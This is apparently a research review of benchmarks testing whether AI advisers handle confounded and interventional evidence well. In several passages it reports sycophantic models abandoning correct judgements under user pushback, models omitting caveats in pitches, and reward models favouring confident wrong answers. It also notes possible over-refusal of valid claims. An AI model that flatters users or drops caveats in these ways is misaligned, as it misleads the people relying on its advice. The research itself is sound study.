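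In the first experiment, models asked for a business plan or pitch almost never added that the benefits may be unproven. This omission could mislead a board that accepts the pitch without checking it. But accepting a user's assumption, as the models did, is different from misreading data.

### Counting caveats instead of recommendations

Even with matching prompts, the caution score would not measure the quality of the advice. An answer can name several confounders, recommend adopting AI next month, and still get a 3, while one that tells the company to wait without explaining why gets at most a 1. Okumura did not count how often the models recommended adoption, so nobody knows whether the advice differed when the models included caveats.

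All six scenarios also have weak evidence, so the score can't detect over-caution.

The second experiment has the same problem. A request to reconsider suggests to the model that something was wrong with its first answer, and the added line repeats the academic prompt's phrase about causal relationships. Okumura could check for this by adding the same line after a sound recommendation based on a randomised trial. If the model then invented a confounder, the line would have made it more suspicious without helping it tell sound recommendations from unsound ones.

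All the prompts were about adopting AI, which also makes the advice harder to judge. A model may have learned elsewhere that AI speeds up certain tasks, so recommending it could be reasonable even if the evidence in the scenario is worthless. The prompts were all in Japanese, and Okumura notes that the results may not carry over to other languages or to fields such as medicine.

The scoring is less of a worry. Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own answers and those of the other three models. Okumura, who designed the scale, did the only human check, rescoring 50 of Opus's practical answers without seeing the original scores. The two sets of scores agreed 90% of the time (kappa 0.79) and never differed by more than one point. Nobody checked the academic answers or any from the other three models, but small scoring errors could hardly turn 50 out of 50 into 0 out of 50.

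The Claude models' answers were also limited to 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), which might have cut off caveats at the end of a long plan. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini had no such limit set, and they gave no more caveats than the Claude models did.

### Headlines written from spurious correlations

An older study, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), always gave models the evidence but asked for headlines instead of advice. It gave GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a research abstract about each of 100 absurd correlations from the website Spurious Correlations and asked them to write a headline as a journalist would.

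Three of the researchers sorted the headlines by type of claim. For example, "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" is a direct causal claim, whereas a headline about a "surprising link" is only correlational. GPT-4o Mini made unjustified causal claims in 35% of its headlines and Gemini in 34%. Claude's rate was lower, close to the 22% an earlier study found in press releases written by people.

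In a second version, the user mistakenly described the correlation as causal. All three models then wrote more causal headlines, and GPT-4o Mini's rate increased the most, by 17%. Even then, Claude wrote causal headlines less often than the other two models had in the first version.

These meme headlines are weak evidence about advice, because nobody is likely to act on them and a model might write a causal one as a joke. The second version is more relevant, because people who ask for advice often say what they already believe. But all three models are from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

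### Recognising a flaw and still accepting the claim

Researchers have since tested models on weak evidence in health, finance, policy and data analysis. These tests cover parts of the problem, including whether a model that notices a flaw changes its conclusion. None compares how a model responds to the same confounded evidence when asked for analysis and when asked for advice.

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 cases in ten domains, including medicine, finance and everyday life. A typical case presents evidence and a causal claim for the model to judge. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball get better scores, but they are also more experienced and train harder. A good answer rejects the claim, identifies the confounding and asks for the missing comparison, such as one that randomly assigns balls to players of similar skill.

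Researchers used 1,000 cases with known flaws to measure how often each model identified the flaw and whether its final answer accounted for it.

| Model | Identified the flaw | Identified it, and final answer reflected it | Identified it, but final answer didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% | 41.7% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.2% | 32.0% | 55.2% |
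| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% | 31.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.4% | 26.3% | 51.1% |

All of these models often recognised a problem without drawing the right conclusion. If they do the same when giving advice, a score that counts only caveats would make them look much more careful than they are.

These figures may overstate how often the models accepted false claims. In another set of 1,360 cases where a correlation made a false causal claim tempting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the claim only 1.5% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the same model disregarding a flaw in 55% of the first set, so the first measure may also penalise hesitant or incomplete answers. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped vet the benchmark's cases, which may have made its score on the second set too favourable.

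*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) describes the same mismatch in models' written reasoning. For example, a model may correctly observe that how sick the patients were confounds a comparison, then label the causal claim valid. This happened especially when the user pushed for a particular answer. The paper is not independent confirmation, because it uses 454 cases from the same benchmark, which Chang co-authored.

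Geng and colleagues also included valid claims supported by evidence such as randomised trials and lotteries. In a balanced set of 100 cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rejected every invalid claim, but GPT-5.2 accepted 90% of the valid ones and Sonnet 4.5 accepted 60%. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 40% of the valid claims. Subtracting the acceptance rate for invalid claims from the rate for valid claims gives a measure similar to evidence sensitivity. GPT-5.2 scores 90 points on this measure, Sonnet 4.5 scores 60 and Haiku scores 36. These scores measure how well the models judge claims, so they don't show what the models would recommend.

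Finally, they tested whether models would stick to correct judgements when a user challenged them. Across 304 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 97% to 27% after the challenge, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 88% to 85%. This is another reason to be careful with Okumura's second experiment, because asking a model to think again may make it abandon a good answer as well as improve a bad one.

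### Health advice

The prompts in the largest test of health advice contain no evidence. In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) asked 35 models questions covering 142 official recommendations on preventive care. One question was whether a 70-year-old man who has smoked should be screened for a swollen abdominal artery. They compared the answers with the advice of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which grades preventive care by the evidence for it.

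| Task force's position | Agreement, 2025 models | Agreement, 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends, substantial benefit (A) | 85% | 93% |
| Recommends, moderate benefit (B) | 73% | 84% |
| Depends on the person (C) | 92% | 95% |
| Recommends against (D) | 62% | 83% |
| Evidence insufficient (I) | 28% | 41% |

Agreement was lowest for the 58 of 142 recommendations where the evidence was insufficient. An AI judge classified 98% of the answers in 2025 and 85% in 2026 as equivocating or telling the user to seek more information, so the low agreement does not mean that the models usually urged people to have unproven tests. Advice to talk to a doctor fits a recommendation that depends on the person, but a patient who receives it doesn't learn that nobody knows whether the test helps.

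Newer models did better. The best model in 2025 agreed with the task force 67% of the time, and the best in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed 88% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored about 60% in both years, so the improvement probably reflects better models rather than an easier test.

When Johnson and Gaissmaier asked for a grade instead of advice, the best models' grades matched the task force's 86% of the time in 2025 and 94% in 2026. The models' advice apparently conveyed less about the evidence than they could report when asked, although they may have memorised the published grades. However, *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* reports that the strength of medical evidence could be recovered from models' internal representations but not from the grades the models gave.

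The agreement rates also depend on a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which judged every answer twice. Its verdicts were very consistent between the two rounds (kappa 0.89 in 2025 and 0.94 in 2026), but nobody compared them with human ratings. The prompts contain no studies, so the test can't show whether a model would recognize a confounded one.

A 2025 contingency-judgement test by Carro and colleagues gave models medical evidence in which the treatments had no link to recovery. On a scale where 50 meant "quite effective", GPT-4o Mini rated the treatments 76 on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. The ratings were no lower for invented medicines, so the models weren't just relying on information about real ones.

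Models can also turn findings into advice when a user only asks for a summary. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) gives the example of a paper that says its results support the Mediterranean diet for people who already have heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary said that these patients should consider it as a preferred diet. The change is fairly mild because the original wording was already close to a recommendation.

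Asking for an accurate summary raised the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion by 90% (95% confidence interval: 11% to 226%). A general request to be accurate may therefore be much less useful than a request to consider causes.

### Data analysis

*CausalDS* tests whether AI agents refuse to estimate an effect that the data cannot determine. Each agent gets a story, a table of data and a question. In one story, farmers with permeable subsoil are more likely to irrigate, and they lose less soil to erosion. Irrigation itself increases erosion, so comparing farmers who irrigate with those who don't would make irrigation look less damaging than it is. The table has no column for subsoil, so the agent can't adjust for it.

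Some models correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. Their most common reasoning error was claiming that the data determined an effect when the data did not. On the exam designed to resemble real analyses, GPT-6 Astra was the best at deciding when to answer.

Some of these errors may be easier to defend than they seem, because many involved an instrumental variable, like the water company in CLadder's cholera question. An adviser can still give a useful estimate with an instrumental variable if it states the extra assumption the method needs.

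Answers also varied between attempts. On a set of 34 questions about facts or whether to abstain, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 answered 82% correctly at least once in three attempts, but only 65% correctly all three times. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 100% and 94%. Depending on the model, a user who asks once could therefore get a warning or a confident estimate partly by luck.

But the agents had an explicit option to abstain, and the questions were about causal analysis, not whether a farmer should irrigate. An agent that correctly declines to estimate the effect of irrigation might still recommend it if a farmer asks for advice, or recommend against it because of the possible harm.

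### Policy and financial advice

AI advisers may have particular difficulty with evidence that contradicts common sense. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on published findings from economics and social science and found that they systematically failed on counter-intuitive cases. This could matter for confounded evidence, where the correlation often supports the intuitive answer and only a trial contradicts it. For example, workplace wellness programmes appear to save money in correlational data, but trials contradict this.

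*Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?* (2026) uses real market news and data to test whether models can infer hidden causes. It warns against using the benchmark for investment advice because the causal diagrams are hypotheses generated by language models. For the same reason, the diagrams would be a poor standard for judging an adviser's recommendations.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a task in which language models choose which of two companies to invest in. An example in its prompts gives one company four good reports and one bad, and the other sixteen good and four bad. Both have 80% good reports, and the researchers instruct the model to treat them as equal.

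Outside the test, preferring the second company could be sensible, because twenty reports are stronger evidence of a good record than five. If every possible rate of good reports is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next report is good is (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 71%, for the first company and (16 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 77%, for the second. A test of advice shouldn't count this preference as an illusion unless the prompt rules out such reasoning.

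*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) comes closest to a matched test of recommendations. In one of its scenarios, a user with $20,000 in savings is thinking of investing $8,000 in a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and another gives a 40% chance of no positive financial outcome. The model must answer yes, no or uncertain, so the researchers can see whether wording alone changes its recommendation.

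But the prompts don't explain where the 60% comes from or what would happen without the action. The health scenarios, about treatment for a chronic condition, have the same gap. Researchers could turn them into matched cases by stating that 60% of patients who took the treatment improved, compared with 40% of those who did not, and varying how the patients came to take it.

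## Advisers that can run experiments before recommending

The advisers in the tests so far had to work with evidence that someone else had collected, but an AI agent that controls a system can collect its own. An agent managing a website can show a new page to half the visitors, and one running a greenhouse can change the lighting and measure the harvest. Such an adviser can run a trial first instead of either trusting a confounded correlation or declining to act.

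An adviser that can run experiments can fail in ways that an adviser with fixed evidence can't. Suppose an employer lets its adviser run 15 small trials, but there are 25 possible health programmes, each of which might need a different number of sessions. The adviser could interpret every trial correctly and still have nothing useful to recommend, because it never tried the programme that works.

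### ACED's repair suite

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on problems in which an agent can run experiments before recommending an action. In each problem, a production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has lost output, and the agent has to find a fix. A structural causal model, hidden from the agent, determines the result of every experiment, so the researchers can calculate the effect of any recommendation, including one the agent never tried.

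The agent reads a report listing about 25 controls and 26 measurements. Some controls act on the cause of the loss, while others only relieve its symptoms, do harm or have no effect. The names fit the greenhouse setting, but the researchers assign the roles at random, so the agent can't rely on what it already knows about greenhouses.

At each turn, the agent can measure 400 units of the system as they currently run, which gives observational evidence. It can also set any controls to any values on a fresh batch of 400 units, which gives interventional evidence. It can otherwise analyse the stored data with Python or submit its answer. It has 15 experiments and 32 turns.

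In one greenhouse, the irrigation system runs about 12 times a day, but the best setting is 25.6 times a day. The shortfall causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves. Soil moisture and canopy temperature correlate with yield, but only because a hidden difference between groups of plants affects all three. Correcting the irrigation raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre a week.

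Chen and colleagues score a recommendation by how much of the possible improvement it achieves. Let U(a) be the expected output after action a, U(∅) the output if nobody changes anything, and a* the best action that a search of the hidden model finds. The benefit recovered is

B(a) = max(0, [U(a) − U(∅)] / [U(a*) − U(∅)])

A harmful recommendation scores 0, the same as doing nothing. A recommendation passes if it scores at least 0.9. In the greenhouse, the possible gain is about 350 grams, so to pass, the agent has to recommend a setting that gains at least 315 grams.

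The agent must also explain the problem by naming a measurement that marks the hidden cause, listing the factors that correlate with the outcome only because of confounding, and stating whether each effective control raises or lowers output. The researchers count a world as "accepted" only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

### When the correlation points the wrong way

The worlds have nine kinds of causal structure. In one, confounded reversal, the correlation has the opposite sign to the effect. For example, half the beds in an imaginary greenhouse have good soil and half have poor soil, but nobody has recorded which. Growers tend to turn up the lamps on struggling beds.

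| | Lamps low | Lamps high |
|---|---|---|
| Yield on good soil | 900 | 1,000 |
| Yield on poor soil | 600 | 700 |
| Share of these beds with good soil | 80% | 20% |
| Average yield in the records | 840 | 760 |
| Average yield if every bed has this setting | 750 | 850 |

Brighter lamps add 100 to the yield of every bed, but in the records, beds with brighter lamps yield 80 less. An adviser that relies on the records would turn all the lamps down. The average yield would then fall from 800 to 750, and the adviser would score 0.

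An agent could discover the mistake with two experiments, one batch with the lamps low and another with them high. But it also needs to know how bright the lamps should be. If an even brighter setting would bring the average to 900, the "high" setting recovers only (850 − 800) / (900 − 800), or half, of the possible benefit, and fails. The agent needs more experiments to find a setting that yields at least 890.

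In ACED's confounded-reversal worlds, GPT-6 Astra found a working fix 56% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 38%. Each GPT model made three attempts at each of six worlds, succeeding in 10 and 7 of 18 attempts respectively, so the gap between them could easily be chance. The Opus figure covers 60 worlds. These rates don't show how often the correlation misled the agents, because a fix could fail by moving the right control the wrong way, moving it the right way but not far enough, or using the wrong control.

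### Results across the nine structures

The table shows how often each model found a working fix, whether or not it could explain the problem.

| What the agent has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a confounded factor and change an upstream setting | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Compare interventions because the records leave out some cases | 56% | 50% | 58% |
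| Move a control against the correlation | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Find the one setting that affects a hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Ignore a control that improves only the reported outcome | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Find a dose that is neither too low nor too high | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Combine two controls that do little separately | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Fix two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Treat only the subgroup that benefits, and fix a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

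Problems with two causes were harder for the models than misleading correlations. All three models almost always failed on them, perhaps because fixing one cause brings only part of the benefit and the agent then has to keep looking.

With the explanation included, GPT-6 Astra was accepted in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. These rates vary a lot between runs on the same 54 worlds. GPT-6.1 Sol's was 43% in the first run and 22% in the second.

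Opus found a working fix in about 38% of these worlds, so it explained more than half of its successes poorly. A greenhouse owner may not mind until the system changes. Meder and Hagmayer's experiments with genes showed that someone who knows only that an action worked can't tell whether it will still work after such a change.

ACED's prompt describes the experiments the agent can run and how the researchers will grade its answer. An ordinary user might just ask how to raise the yield, and these results don't show how often an adviser would run an experiment on its own initiative.

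### A script that starts from correlations

Chen and colleagues also tried a simple script that uses no language model. It measures one batch, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and searches for the best dose of the one or two that work best. The script found a working fix in 53% of all 540 worlds, and Opus found one in 36.5% of the same worlds. GPT-6 Astra also averaged 53%, but on the smaller set of 54 worlds. Choosing controls and doses at random worked in 8% of worlds.

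The correlation-based script does well in worlds where correlations mislead because it uses them only to decide what to test, then bases its recommendation on the experiments. In the greenhouse with the lamps, it would test the lamps because their setting is correlated with yield, then find that brighter is better. An adviser can likewise use confounded evidence to choose what to test.

The script never fixed a world with two independent causes or a hidden subgroup. On the other seven structures, it averaged about 68% and Astra about 67%. The comparison somewhat favours the script, because its designers knew how the worlds worked and it kept all its data in memory. The agents saw only the latest result and their notes from the previous turn, unless they wrote code to look up earlier data.

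Some models clearly did better when Chen and colleagues showed them the full history of their investigations. GPT-6 Astra fixed 65% of worlds, up from 50% in its first run, and Opus improved from 39% to 52%, but GPT-6.1 Sol barely changed. Opus's rate rose to 48% with 30 experiments, twice as many as before, but that increase could be due to chance.

In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), a standard algorithm also beat language models at working out a causal diagram from observational data and a few interventions. The algorithm, combined with a simple rule for choosing interventions, had an F1 score of 42.7%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.9% for GPT-5.4. Random diagrams scored 23.6%. Sonnet scored slightly higher, 36.1%, when it couldn't intervene.

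These are older models, and the worlds exactly match the algorithm's assumptions, including that there are no hidden confounders. Most users' problems don't meet those assumptions, so the result is not a good reason to prefer this algorithm to a language model for everyday advice.

### Choosing what to test

Chen and colleagues traced every experiment the agents ran to find out where investigations went wrong. In more than half of the worlds, most open-weight models never tested a control that acts on the cause by itself. The strongest models tested the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that works. Agents that ran a working fix almost always recommended it, so the main weakness was choosing what to test.

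However, a working fix is easy to recognise in most of these worlds because it sharply raises output in a batch of 400 units. The finding therefore doesn't show that agents interpret confounded evidence well. An agent that trusts a misleading correlation may waste its experiments on the wrong controls, and its record would look much like that of an agent that doesn't know what to test.

Agents sometimes abandon good solutions when feedback is noisier. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on designing drones to survive dangerous missions. In one scenario, bad weather destroys some antennas, and drones without a working antenna are harder for the enemy to detect, so most of the survivors have damaged antennas. An agent might conclude from this that it should strengthen the antennas, but that would make the drones easier to detect.

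Each agent could test 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved 68% survival, while the best possible designs achieve 78–85%. Agents tried too few designs and drifted away from good ones they had already found. Bad luck may explain some of the drift, because in a batch of 20, a design with a true survival rate of 75% will show 60% or less about one time in ten.

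*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about how models choose experiments. Agents had to find the direct causes of an outcome by buying observations and experiments. When the researchers supplied experiments that changed one variable and held the others fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds. In 15 other attempts, it had the causal diagram and only needed to estimate the size of each effect, but it ran no such experiments.

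In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a task that involved predicting a crystal's frequency. GPT-5-mini was right in 48% of four-variable problems when it chose its own interventions and 90% when the researchers supplied a well-chosen series. However, it got more of the causal diagram wrong with the supplied series, so its predictions improved without a better understanding of the causal structure.

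Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of the errors in their benchmark to the choice of experiments rather than the interpretation of results. This figure partly reflects their scoring rule, which assigns each error to the earliest step that went wrong. If an agent never tests a variable, a mistake about that variable can't count as a misreading of the evidence.

Some of these errors also matter less for advice. When the supplied experiments let other variables change, Sonnet found exactly the right direct causes in only 9 of 15 worlds, because indirect causes also affected the outcome. But an employer needs to know only the total effect of coaching on health, including any effect from changing what people eat, and an experiment that lets diet change measures that total.

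Larger budgets help agents succeed, but don't necessarily make them better experimenters. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a budget 125 times larger raised the success rate from 17% to 78%. Even then, agents ran an experiment that held the other variables fixed in only 15% of attempts. In CausaLab, agents used only about half of the interventions they were allowed, whether they succeeded or failed. Many failed because they settled on an explanation that didn't fit the data they already had. Asking GPT-5-mini to check its explanation against the data raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%.

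Liu and colleagues also gave three models a written five-step procedure for running experiments. All three began holding other variables fixed, which none had done before, and they found the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of worlds. GPT-6 Astra found the right causes in every world without the procedure.

### When the question names the comparison

ACED's question suite leaves agents less to work out. Its easier part has 50 yes/no questions that name the comparison to make, such as whether one variable affects another. The agent has four turns to request data and answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 got all 50 right with ACED's "modular" agent, which handles planning, coding, interpretation and experiment design in separate steps. Opus 5.5 scored 98% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%.

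The harder part has 70 tasks, mostly decisions that must meet a condition. In one, the agent has to speed up the detection of disorders in a screening programme without causing more false positives. An expanded test panel raises the rate of early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves the rate of multiple false positives at about 78%. Whole-genome sequencing raises early detection to 74.2% and multiple false positives to 84.4%, so it fails the condition.

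Opus 5.5 got 94% of these harder tasks right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90%, although Gemini was accepted in almost none of the repair worlds. Naming the goal and the conditions probably helps a lot. But the repair worlds also involve more controls, plus doses and combinations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the task's wording.

GPT-6 Astra, the best model at repairs, scored surprisingly low on the question suite with the modular agent. It scored much higher with a single prompt for everything.

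| Model | Yes/no questions, modular | Yes/no questions, single prompt with code | Harder tasks, modular | Harder tasks, single prompt with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 94% | 41% | 77% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66% | 92% | 47% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 100% | 71% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 98% | 94% | 86% |

On the harder tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower with the modular agent than the 45% it got by guessing without any data on a somewhat larger set of tasks. But it scored 94% on the yes/no questions with a different set-up, which would be unlikely if it couldn't reason about causes. The low scores therefore probably have more to do with how the model and the modular agent work together than with the model's causal reasoning.

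The four-turn limit may make such problems worse. A separate program translates each request for data into a form the simulator accepts, and a rejected request still uses up a turn. The program accepted 93.8% of requests from Claude models but 79.4% from the others. If rejections were independent, an agent making three requests at the lower acceptance rate would have at least one rejected about half the time, compared with 17% at the higher rate. But Claude Opus 4.6 also did badly on the yes/no questions with the modular agent, so rejected requests are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

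### People and models choosing their own tests

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared 306 adults with six models on a simpler task. Learners had to work out which of four objects were "nexioms", which can switch on a machine. Any one nexiom is enough under an "OR" rule, while an "AND" rule requires all the nexioms to be on the machine together. Learners could test any combination of objects and stop when they liked.

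The AND rule is harder to discover because a single object never starts the machine. If there are two nexioms, the learner can find them in five tests by putting all four objects on the machine and then removing each one in turn, since the machine stops only when a nexiom is missing. People ran 9.6 tests on average under the AND rule and 6.4 under the OR rule.

| Learner | Right objects and rule, AND | Right objects and rule, OR |
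|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally did worse than the top human participants under the AND rule. But they define top participants as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and newer models may do better still.

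People learned more when they chose the tests. Under the AND rule, 69% of people who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of people who watched the same tests and results. In a third group, people proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. The models always chose their own tests, so the study doesn't show whether choosing helps them as it helps people.

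The nexiom task has no confounding because every result comes from an intervention. It therefore tests whether a learner can choose informative experiments, but not whether a misleading correlation would lead it to choose the wrong ones.

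## Finding the cause of bad advice and correcting it

An adviser might recommend coaching because 62% of the staff who joined ended the year in good health, compared with 38% of the others. This mistake has at least four possible causes. The model may be unable to identify exercise as a possible explanation for the gap. It may be able to, but fail to do so when the user asks for a plan. It may have a sound trial in the prompt and still give more weight to the observational records. Or its training text may have made it so likely to recommend coaching that the figures hardly affect its advice.

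The right correction depends on the cause. A reminder to consider other explanations might be enough for a model that can recognise confounding, but it won't help one that can't.

### Telling the causes apart

| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reason about confounding | A direct causal question and a request for advice, with the same evidence | Both answers are wrong |
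| It doesn't apply its reasoning to advice | The same two requests | The analysis is right and the advice is wrong |
| Observational records outweigh a trial | The trial alone, and the trial together with the records | The advice is right only without the records |
| It relies on beliefs absorbed from text | The same figures for a familiar product and an invented one | The advice changes with the name |

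Starting with invented products is best, because a model that is sure coaching works could get both questions wrong even if it can reason about confounding.

Testing whether an adviser lets observational records outweigh a trial requires a trial that settles the question. Suppose another branch of the company offered coaching by lottery to half of its 2,000 staff, and 50% of each group ended the year in good health. The 95% confidence interval rules out a benefit of more than about 4.4 percentage points. If coaching costs $50 a person and good health is worth $1,000, coaching pays only when the benefit exceeds 5 points, so the employer shouldn't buy it. If an adviser reaches this conclusion from the trial alone but recommends coaching when the prompt also includes the observational figures of 62% and 38%, it has let those figures outweigh the trial. Another version of the prompt should replace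 them with irrelevant figures of the same length, to check whether any extra numbers would change the recommendation.

Existing results mostly suggest that models can do the reasoning but don't apply it. Geng and colleagues found that models often identified a flaw without changing their conclusion. In Okumura's study, models added causal caveats when asked to reconsider, although the request told them to think about causes.

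*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar failure in a maze, where the open model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers estimated the model's position from its internal activations and its preferences from its moves, then calculated how much less value each move had than the best available move. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

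But the estimated preferences predicted only 29% of the model's moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore be error in the estimates. Navigating a maze is also very different from giving advice about coaching.

### Evidence-type competition

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that observational records can outweigh interventional ones. Xun trained small models from scratch on artificial worlds, each a structural causal model with 5 to 12 variables. In the 50 test worlds, raising X raises Y, but a hidden confounder makes the two negatively correlated. Given a few records from a world, the model predicts Y after X is set to each of five values. Xun fits a line to the predictions and counts a clear upward slope as right, a clear downward slope as having the wrong sign,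 and anything in between as flat.

Xun trained separate models on different kinds of records. Each model had about 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The mixed model received four observational records and two from interventions on X.

| Records the model saw | Right sign | Flat | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Mixed | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

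Each record contains random noise, so even a perfect reader of the interventional records would get the sign wrong in about 9% of worlds, or four or five in 50. This could account for all the errors in the bottom row.

The 29 wrong signs in the top row are less serious than they look, because observational records alone can't show what X does to Y if there is a hidden confounder. The mixed model is more relevant to advice, since it had interventional records and still got the sign wrong in 19 worlds.

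Xun next changed the mixed model's records without retraining it. Doubling the number of interventional records made no difference. When Xun removed the observational records, the model got the sign right in 7 of 9 worlds. Nine worlds are very few, but the model also improved in a larger test of 33. It was right in 16 worlds with the real observational numbers, 25 with zeros in their place, and 21 with observational records from an unrelated world. Any plausible numbers may therefore do some harm, although the difference between 16 and 21 could be chance.

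The model also got the sign wrong more often when it saw more observational records. In a set of 37 worlds, it did so in one world when it saw one record, in three when it saw two, and in 11 when it saw four.

Training on more interventional examples didn't solve the problem for models that saw only observational records in the test. As the share of interventional examples in training rose from zero to 100%, these models predicted larger effects but still inferred the direction of the effects from the correlation.

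Relying on the correlation usually works in these worlds, because most pairs of variables have no hidden confounder. Xun tested the models on pairs chosen to make this approach fail. The mixed model also saw only two noisy interventional records at a time, so giving some weight to the observational ones was reasonable. In a test of advisers, the trial should be large enough that an adviser has no good reason to do this.

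Another flaw may have made the 41 correct answers look better than they were. X had a positive effect in every training world, so a model could do well just by predicting increases. On problems adapted from CLadder, the model trained only on interventions got the sign wrong in 24 of 27 worlds with negative effects. Xun then retrained the models with positive and negative effects equally likely. In worlds like those in its training, the interventional model's slope now averaged 74% of the true one. Mixed records still stopped a model from learning what interventions do, but the mixed model now predicted almost no effect instead of one with the wrong sign. On the CLadder problems, the bias towards positive effects remained.

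### From small models to commercial assistants

At about 0.93 billion parameters, the mixed model still got the sign wrong in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave a usable answer (32%), compared with 3 of 50 (6%) for the interventional model. But the larger interventional model was much worse at the basic task than the small one. It was right in only 14 worlds and gave flat answers in 33. Xun could not tell whether size or the training schedule caused this. Results from two sizes that performed so differently don't establish a trend for models hundreds of times larger.

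The error rates of Xun's models are a poor guide to those of commercial assistants. Xun's models had a vocabulary of 41 symbols and had to work out from numbers that a trial is better evidence than a survey. Commercial assistants also learn from text, which includes many explanations of why this is so.

The method generalises better than the numerical results. Researchers could give an assistant the randomised estimate from the Illinois wellness study, which shows no clear effect of the programme on medical spending, and ask whether to buy the programme to save money. They could then add the observational estimate, which shows a large saving, and see whether the advice changes.

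### Training for user approval

Companies train assistants partly on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. If raters dislike caveats, assistants may learn to leave them out. Okumura suggests this may explain the missing caveats but didn't test it.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters reward confidence and penalise hedging, but it reports no experiment of its own. *One Bias After Another* (2026) provides more direct evidence by adding an expression of uncertainty to the start of some answers and measuring how reward models scored them. All the reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were not hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

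The experiment shows a bias against general expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". But raters may like a causal caveat such as "these staff chose coaching themselves", because it gives the employer useful information. The experiment also measured the scores of reward models, not the advice of assistants trained with them.

Chang found the opposite problem, that models rejected valid causal claims, and suggests that safety training may teach them to refuse. Training can therefore explain both too few caveats and too many, depending on what raters and developers reward. Chang acknowledges that tracing the behaviour to a particular stage of training requires access to the models' weights and training records.

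To test whether preference training leads assistants to omit causal caveats, developers could show a reward model the randomised and confounded versions of the coaching case and have it score the same advice with and without a caveat. A good reward model would score the advice higher with the caveat only in the confounded version. Developers could also compare how well an assistant responds to differences in evidence before and after preference training. Until someone runs these tests, preference training remains a plausible but unestablished cause of missing caveats.

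If the reward is at fault, developers could change it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right expects p − λ(1 − p) points from answering, so answering pays only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 100, a value the paper suggests for medical diagnosis.

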